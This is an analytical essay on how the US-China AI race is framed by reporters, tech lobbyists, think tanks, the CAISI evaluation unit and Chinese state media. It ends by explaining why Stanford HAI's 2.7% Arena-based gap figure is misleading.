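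Restrictions on reporters' access to China make almost every story about Chinese AI harder to report, except the story about who is ahead. A reporter can read a table of benchmark scores without a visa, and if the model is open-weight, an expert in California can download it and give an opinion the same day. Finding out from abroad how a hospital in Chengdu uses the model, or what the engineers who built it think they are doing, takes much longer.

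Zhou's reporting shows that the restrictions do not rule out other stories. After DeepSeek's release, she read posts on X in which the company's researchers discussed technical problems with their American counterparts. The posts gave her the impression that the researchers were proud of the model as a scientific achievement and wanted to share it. One of her sources said that young people in China were inspired by companies such as OpenAI and were not trying to unseat America. She thinks Chinese technology companies mostly want to build their brands and survive fierce competition at home, and that many would like to sell to Americans and stay out of politics.

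This is one reporter's account, and it includes no figures on visas or refused interviews. Her sources may also have reasons to play down the rivalry, since a company that hopes for American customers is unlikely to describe itself as a weapon against America. And an engineer's motives do not show what the Chinese government intends to do with the results. Zhou acknowledged that politics matters, but objected to starting every interview with the assumption that it explains everything.

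### What race coverage does to readers

Alon Zoizner's *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021) combines 54 findings from 32 published and unpublished studies, with 38,658 participants. Strategic coverage made people more cynical about politics (d = 0.32), reduced their knowledge of political substance (d = −0.31) and lowered their opinion of the news items (d = −0.22). Zoizner found no evidence that it reduced political participation.

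The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores are spread. If scores on a knowledge quiz have a standard deviation of two questions, a *d* of −0.31 means that people who saw strategic coverage got about 0.6 fewer questions right on average than those who did not. If cynicism scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw strategic coverage was more cynical than about 63% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the coverage had no effect. These effects are fairly small, but they could matter if they apply to millions of readers.

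Trexler's experiment suggests how the loss of knowledge might happen. He showed 2,233 American adults three political news stories. Each story had the same four body paragraphs for everyone, but their order and the headline varied. Some versions put the consequences for policy and democracy first, while others led with conflict, prediction or insider jargon, or used a clickbait headline. Participants then answered four questions about each story. Those who had seen the less informative versions got about 0.1 fewer answers right when reading time was unlimited and 0.64 fewer when it was limited to 30 seconds.

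The questions covered points that the policy paragraph made most clearly, so part of the loss arose simply because people remember what they read first. It is therefore hard to say whether prediction or conflict interferes with learning in any other way, but many people do read only the top of a story. The losses were largest among the least politically engaged. Participants also rated the less informative versions just as informative as the others, so editors are unlikely to hear complaints from readers who are learning less.

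The finding about knowledge probably applies to AI better than the others. Readers of political news can often fill in what a story leaves out, because they know roughly what a senator does. Many know much less about what a frontier model is for, and an article that begins with the model's rank does little to help them. The finding about cynicism is harder to apply. Most of that research measures what people think of their own politicians, and it is unclear whether the equivalent in AI would be distrust of the companies, of Washington or of China.

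Race coverage might improve relations between rivals in some settings. Zoizner, Shenhav and Sheafer argue in *Strategy News Is Good News* that coverage of political strategy reduces hostility between supporters of different parties. Readers of a horse-race story about AI might similarly come to see Chinese companies as ordinary competitors. Arms-race stories seem less likely to have this effect because they describe the rival as a danger.

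Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found that a frame has less effect when people also encounter a competing one. Election campaigns supply competing frames almost automatically, because each candidate's staff gives reporters a different account of the same event. Reporters covering Chinese AI have fewer sources for a competing account while the companies' founders decline interviews. American readers see other frames in stories about jobs, safety or schools, but these stories seldom explain what a Chinese company was trying to achieve with its latest model.

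## What companies and governments gain from the race story

Many American executives whom reporters quote on Chinese AI want something from Washington that a race with China would justify. The fullest account of their lobbying is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It came out in May 2026 and previewed an academic paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

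Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has ties to several parties in this debate. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, has close links with Anthropic and has funded policy institutes including CSET. The article discloses these links and treats Anthropic as one of the promoters of the race story. But it also argues throughout that the story is overstated, so it is more reliable on the companies' actions than on their motives.

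### Requests that cite China

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale supplies data and software to AI developers and the military. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had previously told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If Congress decided to close that gap, an obvious customer for Scale would be the Defense Department, which had awarded it a $249 million deal in 2022. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, was one of the three signatories of the White House's "Winning the Race" plan six months after the advertisement.

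OpenAI cited China in support of a longer list of requests. Its submission to the White House on the planned AI strategy mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's count, in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright limits on training data. All three would benefit the company even if China had no AI industry. The link to China is plausible in some cases, since a Chinese developer that ignores copyright has an advantage over an American one that pays for books. But citing China for every proposal doesn't help officials decide which proposals matter.

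Meta's main concern was regulation by the states. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 urging Americans to protect their "competitive edge" over China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the same message about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

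Some of this money now goes directly into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that the fund raised more than $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also launched two super PACs.

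Other campaigns pay influencers to spread the message. In May 2026 the American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run an influencer campaign. People's Daily Online (2026) says the campaign promoted American AI and portrayed Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and young people, but the outlet is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in discrediting the campaign. If its description is accurate, the campaign spread race framing that the published counts of news articles would not include.

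### Whether the argument works

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about the need to beat the Chinese. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, quoted him alongside Hashim, who argued that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

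These accounts agree, but they are not independent measurements. Andreessen was describing his own powers of persuasion, and Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote the paper behind its article. Lobbyists may also keep using an argument because their clients like it. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* suggested that in the United States the race is more "a rationalization of policy" than its main motive. The timing of Trump's first decisions on AI gives this some support, since he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before OpenAI had sent its submission. If officials already intended to deregulate, the companies mostly gave them a public reason for doing so.

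The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that favours stronger regulation, told Congress that the loudest supporters of the race story came from the technology industry and the defence establishment. It said the story had created support in both parties for faster AI development and had helped opponents of regulation. However, a literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, concluded that the framing came largely from officials and commentators who saw AI as central to national security because the same systems have civilian and military uses. It also noted critics' charge that the story serves commercial interests. Companies could therefore have adopted a fear already common in Washington.

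A commercial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if investors believe him, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would also have made those investments.

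Evidence about a claim is more useful than evidence about the speaker's motives. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". A reporter who hears such a claim can ask what the project is called, who runs it and how much it costs.

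### Nvidia and Anthropic

Framing AI as a race does little to resolve the dispute over chip exports. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, says America wins by selling them abroad, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it wins by keeping the best chips away from China.

Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The best version of its case is that selling chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on an American supplier, because engineers write software for the chips they have, and adapting it to another company's chips takes time and money. The developers' payments also help to fund the supplier's next generation of products. If Washington blocks these sales, the developers become guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers, who can use the income to improve their chips and later sell them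 to the rest of the world. David Sacks made much the same case when he was a White House adviser, saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

The controls may also have changed what Chinese companies build. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, but also links them to models that need less compute. It suggests that they may have increased the appeal of models that users can run and adapt on their own machines. If so, withholding chips has helped create a product that competes with American AI abroad.

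Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), he describes selling advanced chips to China as "mortgaging our future as a country". Chinese companies have skilled engineers and plenty of money, so on this view a lack of advanced chips is holding them back. Chips sold this year can train next year's models, and Washington cannot take them back if it changes its mind.

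Perhaps the best evidence for Amodei's view comes from DeepSeek, one of Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In a debate that IT Brief UK reported, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that the chip bans were. His statement is persuasive because he had little to gain by telling Washington that its policy was hurting his company.

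Much of the disagreement depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If it is close and being first brings a lasting advantage, delaying China even briefly is well worth the lost chip sales. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, market share and technical standards will matter more than a lead of a few months. Several officials in the Trump administration doubted that AGI was close, which helps explain why Nvidia's argument appealed to them.

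The two sides also differ on what China would do if it could buy chips freely. Nvidia's case is weaker if Beijing intends to build its own chip industry anyway, and China's 2017 plan listed high-end chips as a weakness five years before the broad American controls. Sales could still slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. Anthropic's case is weaker if Chinese companies can do nearly as well with fewer chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

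Nvidia opposes export controls and Anthropic supports them, and each position fits the company's business. Nvidia loses revenue whenever the government blocks a sale. Anthropic sells access to its models, so the controls don't reduce its sales, and they slow down competitors, some of whom give their models away. Each company would probably make the same argument whether or not it was correct, so a reader learns almost nothing from their positions alone, though the reasons they give still deserve an answer.

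An executive's statement is more informative when it goes against the company's interest. Lisa Su, the chief executive of Nvidia's competitor AMD, also wants American technology to spread abroad, but Axios quoted her as saying that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled". Her concession did AMD little harm because the government already controlled those chips, but it narrows the dispute to less advanced chips.

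The government has a financial interest too. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. This moved policy towards Nvidia's position, and officials could describe the change as a way to win the race, just as their predecessors had described the restrictions. A news story that reports only that America must win leaves out the two companies' disagreement over what winning would require.

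### CAISI and the Commerce Department

The US government also produces its own assessments of who is ahead, mainly through CAISI. The 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists CAISI's other duties, including comparing American and "adversary" systems, opposing foreign rules that burden American technology, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

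An order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI has since become CAISSI.

CAISI therefore compares American and Chinese models while working for one of the competing governments. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and Craig Burkhardt, while acting director of CAISI's parent body, NIST, described its goal as removing barriers to American AI and speeding up its use worldwide. When CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that also serves the interests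 of American companies selling AI abroad.

None of this shows that CAISI's staff altered a score. A department with an interest in the result can influence coverage without changing the tests, by choosing which models to examine, which findings to put first and which reports to release. The department can also benefit from either result, because a large American lead helps sell American products, while a small one helps justify subsidies and lighter regulation.

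In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

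In June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cited the report along with CAISI's published research on security vulnerabilities.

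Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, went further in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published the letter, which contains four main allegations:

- The White House forced out both Burns and Fall.
- CAISI removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies.
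- Someone blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments.
- CAISI stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models.

Khanna attributed these allegations to public reporting, including The Wall Street Journal and Transformer, so his letter does not independently confirm them. It is also inconsistent about Fall, who "resigned" on the first page and was "ousted" on the second. Any block on publication was incomplete. Khanna cited a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. Neither publication contradicts his narrower allegation about censorship findings.

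Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to an official explanation came in October, when The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The three, whose agency assesses the race, would report to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Kratsios, who signed "Winning the Race".

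*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that critics of this arrangement fear officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but said that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

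The critics' concern seems stronger for unpublished work. Outside researchers can repeat a published test of an open-weight model and object if they get a different result, but they cannot check an unreleased report. If CAISI publishes less, reporters will also depend more on figures from companies and private testing firms.

Khanna also has an interest here. He wrote as a member of the opposition less than three months before the midterm elections, and he used the race to support his request, arguing that CAISI urgently needed a permanent director because Chinese models might be only three to six months behind.

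### The narrowing gap in Chinese state media

Chinese state media also report on who is ahead, often using Western figures. In October 2026 the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had fallen to about 3%, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May.

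The same article cited Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March, which is lower than the supposed record. The two organisations evidently measure different things, and a reader comparing only Stanford's March figure with Bloomberg's latest one would see no narrowing. China Daily did not explain the discrepancy. This failing does not seem particularly Chinese, since any newspaper that wants to report a trend can choose a data series that shows one.

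This story can help Chinese companies and officials. A foreign company is more likely to build on a Chinese model if it thinks the model nearly matches the best American one, and Bloomberg's analyst told the newspaper that catching up could help Chinese firms win a larger share of the world market. A narrowing gap also suggests that American export controls have failed. But the story carries a risk for Beijing, because Americans who want tighter controls can quote the same figure.

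People's Daily Online dealt with that risk in June 2026 by calling American warnings of a Chinese AI threat a smear. It quoted Lu Chuanying, a Chinese academic, who said such campaigns protected American firms' market share. It also presented China as a partner for developing countries and stressed that Trump and President Xi had agreed in May to open a dialogue on AI. Together, the two articles use horse-race framing without arms-race framing, presenting China to foreign readers as an almost level competitor that poses no danger.

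*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He was referring to a race to reach artificial superintelligence and turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance. China Daily's article is about products, rankings and market share, so it doesn't contradict him, but it does show that Chinese state media readily promote a contest in which China appears to be gaining.

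The article was partly celebratory, but it also reported weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and using software tools. He added that Chinese AI chips often run on incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting their models. Nvidia could cite this as proof that its hold on Chinese developers is worth keeping, while Anthropic could cite it as proof that the controls are working.

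## Why think tanks write about who is ahead

Reporters who want a view of the AI race from outside the companies and the government often call a think tank, an institute that studies policy and tries to influence it. Researchers there have no AI models to sell, but their institutes need donors and want officials to read their work, and both needs encourage them to write about who is ahead. There is much weaker evidence that donors also influence which country the researchers say is ahead.

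### From an official's question to a headline

Think tank research often starts with a client's request. RAND, a research organisation that began as a US Army Air Forces project in 1946, says its research questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Many of its clients are national security agencies, which have to compare America with its rivals. Officials ask other think tanks for such comparisons too. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Transformer, say people in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race.

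A researcher then answers in a form that busy people will read. After a surprise such as DeepSeek's R1, this is likely to be a short commentary, because a full study would come too late to affect the first decisions. Reporters quote the author, and they seem to favour certain institutes. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found that articles on US military involvement in Ukraine cited institutes with defence-industry funding seven times as often as institutes without it. This does not prove that the funding led to the citations, since a famous institute attracts both donors and reporters.

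Legislators hear from the same experts, and reporters then cover the hearings. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes one hearing at which Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator said "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said people had generally put Chinese frontier AI about seven months behind. Legislators also take material from the press, as Representative Khanna did in his letter about CAISI. Someone who meets the same estimate in a report, a newspaper and a hearing may mistake it for three pieces of evidence.

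Institutes can use attention at any of these stages to raise more money. *Investing in National Security* (Fontaine and Flournoy, 2025), a December 2025 letter thanking donors, lists advice to the new administration and work on "U.S.-China technology competition" among the year's achievements of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS also tells potential corporate partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations". When CSET announced a larger grant, it mentioned that the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research, and that former staff now worked for the National Security Council and Congress.

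These rewards favour whatever officials are already worried about, not race stories in particular. A report on AI in hospitals could earn them too. The sequence above comes from separate cases, and nobody appears to have followed a single AI report from the first request to the last citation.

### Who pays the institutes

The table shows the minimum amounts of this funding since 2019, as recorded in the public Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026). The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint, compiles the tracker from think tanks' disclosures and uses the lower end when a donation is disclosed as a range. "At most" marks think tanks outside the tracker's top ten for that type of donor. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

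| Institute | Pentagon contractors | Foreign governments | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $1.0m | $18.5m | $1,737.5m |
| CNAS | $8.1m | $3.2m | $4.9m |
| CSIS | $6.2m | $2.2m | at most $2.7m |
| Brookings | $3.9m | $18.5m | at most $2.7m |
| German Marshall Fund | $1.3m | $19.6m | $3.3m |
| Carnegie Endowment | at most $1.0m | $13.8m | $3.7m |

The tracker leaves out much of the money behind research on AI policy because it does not count donations from foundations, individuals or most technology companies. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* says the institute lacked the resources to track every donor. The institute chose the three groups it does track partly to expose the dangers of "an overly militarized American foreign policy".

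CSET expected to receive more than $100 million between 2019 and 2025, mainly from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Much of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists Good Ventures as the largest grantmaker to CNAS, at $3.5 million.

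Some of the RAND money came with few conditions. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) reports that he put part of it into a new centre for China studies. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a separate $6 million gift on similar terms. These sums are large for AI policy but small beside RAND's revenue, which was $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year. RAND's *How We're Funded* shows that just over half of that revenue came from military, homeland security and other national security agencies, and less than 1% from private companies.

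CSIS depends more on business. Its *Corporations* page lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm among donors of $250,000 or more. Google, Microsoft and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML gave at least $100,000 each, and Nvidia and Meta at least $50,000 each. Amazon also gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026).

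Quincy also has donors and a viewpoint. It started in 2019 with money from the foundations of George Soros and Charles Koch, who disagree about much else but both wanted fewer American wars. The same foundations support institutes that Quincy tracks. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* page lists Soros's Open Society Foundations among the largest donors, and RAND lists the Charles Koch Foundation as a client.

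The Quincy Institute's researchers write in their main brief that none of the data in their think tank funding tracker implies causation, but the institute's publicity is less careful. *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggests that funding "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the war. Several of the supporters it names disclose no donors, so the tracker cannot show who funded them. The funding figures are still useful because they come from the think tanks themselves.

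### From the 2021 commission into government

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, did much to bring the idea of an AI race with China into policy. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

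Several people who did the key work on the October 2022 export controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a WIRED report cited by Transformer. They included Matheny, who had also worked at the NSCAI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

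RAND's ideas also reached companies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy", in which allied democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips.

These careers show that think-tank researchers had access to power, but not that they wrote about China to get it. An administration that already wanted to restrict chip sales would naturally hire people who had studied the subject. The prospect of a government job may still influence younger researchers, who can see which specialties lead to one.

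After the commission ended, Schmidt continued its work by launching the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) in October 2021, with the commission's former co-chair Robert Work on the board. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)* (2026), a directory entry, says that the money comes through a Schmidt family foundation. Yll Bajraktari, who runs the project, told senators that he and Schmidt had modelled it on Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller's Special Studies Project of the late 1950s, which Bajraktari called "pivotal in shaping America's Cold War strategy". The founders set up the institute to strengthen America's competitive position, so no client has to ask it who is ahead.

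### Whether donors change the findings

In some documented cases, donors have bought research they wanted. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private report on an international arrangement that had hindered Emirati efforts to import armed drones. According to the Quincy Institute's main brief, which cites The Intercept, Michèle Flournoy, then head of CNAS, sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. He later wrote that the finished study would "help push the debate in the right direction". The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* cites a New York Times investigation which found that a 2014 CSIS report "reflected the defense industry's priorities".

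CSIS probably came closest to this on AI with a sponsored article in The Atlantic, which it produced with the defence contractor Booz Allen after China published its 2017 plan. The article described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as important as the space race. It was labelled as paid content, but a quotation from CSIS in a news story would carry no such label.

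The Quincy Institute considers such arrangements rare, and the best study of donor influence points to subtler effects. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined 45 leading think tanks and interviewed dozens of current and former staff and grant managers about work on nuclear weapons. All 45 took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons. According to Quincy's summary of the interviews, some researchers censored themselves and some donors intervened directly. One grant manager said recipients know they might lose their funding "if they're very disloyal".

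Egeland and Pelopidas also concluded that the most generous donors influence "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive". A foundation can make race research more common by paying people who already want to do it, without asking anyone to change what they write. But the survey had no unfunded institutes to compare with the funded ones, so it can't measure how much difference the money made. The interviews are better evidence that pressure exists than of how often it changes a conclusion. None of this work concerned AI.

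Institutes reply that their independence matters more to them than any one donor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014) argues that a think tank's reputation is its most important asset, and that thousands of donors with competing interests finance the sector. CNAS requires donors to agree in writing that it keeps full control of the content they fund.

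When a think tank's donors disagree on a question, their competing interests offer some protection against bias. CSIS, for example, could offend Nvidia and ASML by recommending tighter export controls, and might offend other donors by recommending looser ones. That protection is weaker when donors share an assumption. Weapons makers and chip companies can both cite a race with China when they want something from Washington, and neither has much reason to fund a study of whether "race" is the right word.

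Even so, Coefficient Giving's grants do not look like an attempt to buy race stories. It made the RAND gifts under its programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which says the race story is overstated. CSET used its long-term funding partly to study how the press frames AI as a competition. Dewey Murdick, then its director, said the funding let researchers choose important topics without being tied to "short-term project deliverables".

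### What institutes said about DeepSeek R1

If donors decided what institutes concluded, institutes with different donors should have reacted differently to R1. Two early commentaries allow a small test. CSIS published *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, by Yasir Atalan, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, by Huw Roberts. RUSI is a British defence institute whose donors include the British and American governments.

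Both writers rejected the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Atalan pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and that AI advances in many steps, with each country using the other's published research. Roberts saw little evidence that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI, and thought China was unlikely to move ahead in the medium term if progress continued to depend on computing power. He and Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund both cited the DeepSeek founder's complaint about access to chips. The fund gets far more money from foreign governments than from contractors.

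They differed more on policy. Atalan wanted targeted export controls instead of blanket ones, while Roberts thought the existing controls might not have had time to work. Atalan's position would suit the chip companies that donate to CSIS, but he also asked for better enforcement against the black market in banned chips. Nothing in the article suggests that a donor influenced it. Two commentaries and a quotation cannot rule out such influence, but they do show that institutes with different donors could reach the same cautious view of who was ahead.

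The two commentaries also accepted much the same question. Roberts argued that R1 was not a turning point, then spent the rest of his article on how China might produce a real one. Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a "Sputnik-level event" unless Washington built more AI infrastructure, encouraged open-source development and revised its export controls. Both commentaries were meant to calm the alarm, but an editor could take a race headline from either.

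Atalan made one much less cautious claim. He noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models shortly before the Lunar New Year, and wrote that the simultaneous releases were "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". He cited no official, document or other source for this, and gave no argument beyond the timing. Rival companies might well hurry to release models before a long national holiday, or bring a release forward when they hear a competitor is about to release one. In the next paragraph he mentioned the "coordination of these releases" as though he had established it.

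The state may have influenced the timing, but the claim is a guess, and a reporter who quoted it would be passing it on with the authority of the institute that, by Quincy's count, testifies most often to the House of Representatives. The claim also makes four companies that compete with one another look like a single opponent.

### The defence that officials ask the question

Think tanks can fairly say they write about who is ahead because policymakers want to know. An institute that ignored the question would leave the answer to companies with products to sell. RAND's clients also pay for research on health, education and housing, so its China work reflects what some of them need.

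Institutes with security funding also publish work that questions the idea of a race. Brookings, which takes money from Amazon and Pentagon contractors, devoted a podcast to whether the United States and China are in an AI race. One of its scholars, Kyle Chan, has told Congress that Chinese laboratories are making "genuine innovations". Donors also fund work on questions other than who is ahead. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, has funded CSIS research on managing the most pressing risks in US-China relations. It also gave CNAS $100,000 for unofficial talks on AI between people from nuclear-armed states.

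Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have gone furthest in rejecting the question of who is ahead. In 2019, Pascal and Hwang recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. When officials ask which country is winning, Sheehan and Cuéllar now answer that "artificial intelligence is winning" and that nobody is ready for what it will bring. Carnegie takes little money from Pentagon contractors, which fits Quincy's view of how such money affects think tanks, but Brookings takes several times as much and has raised similar doubts.

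In their reply, Sheehan and Cuéllar ask officials to consider risks that both countries face, such as accidents and misuse. But an official who has to rule on a chip sale this month still needs an estimate of the gap between them, and can easily get one from another institute.

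## How the gap between models is measured

In 2026, an official who asked how far Chinese AI trailed American AI could have been told 2.7%, eight months, or that it had caught up. All three answers were based on real test results. They differed because the testers gave the models different tasks and calculated the gap from the scores in different ways.

### The 2.7% figure

The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-type ratings, like those used in chess. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by 1,464 to get 2.7%.

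That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions about any pair of models would stay the same, but the 39-point gap would be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4%. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C is the same mistake, since the two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. The percentage also depends on which rating is the denominator. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in its main text. Dividing the same 49-point gap by the higher rating gives the first figure, and dividing it by the lower rating gives the second.

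The difference in points does have a meaning. The chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For 39 points this gives 0.556, so the American model's answer wins about 56% of the time. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind the leading American model, the figure was 51%. By contrast, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points in May 2023, a win rate of 73%. Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed" is therefore a fair description of Arena's votes, although the percentage attached to it doesn't describe them fairly.

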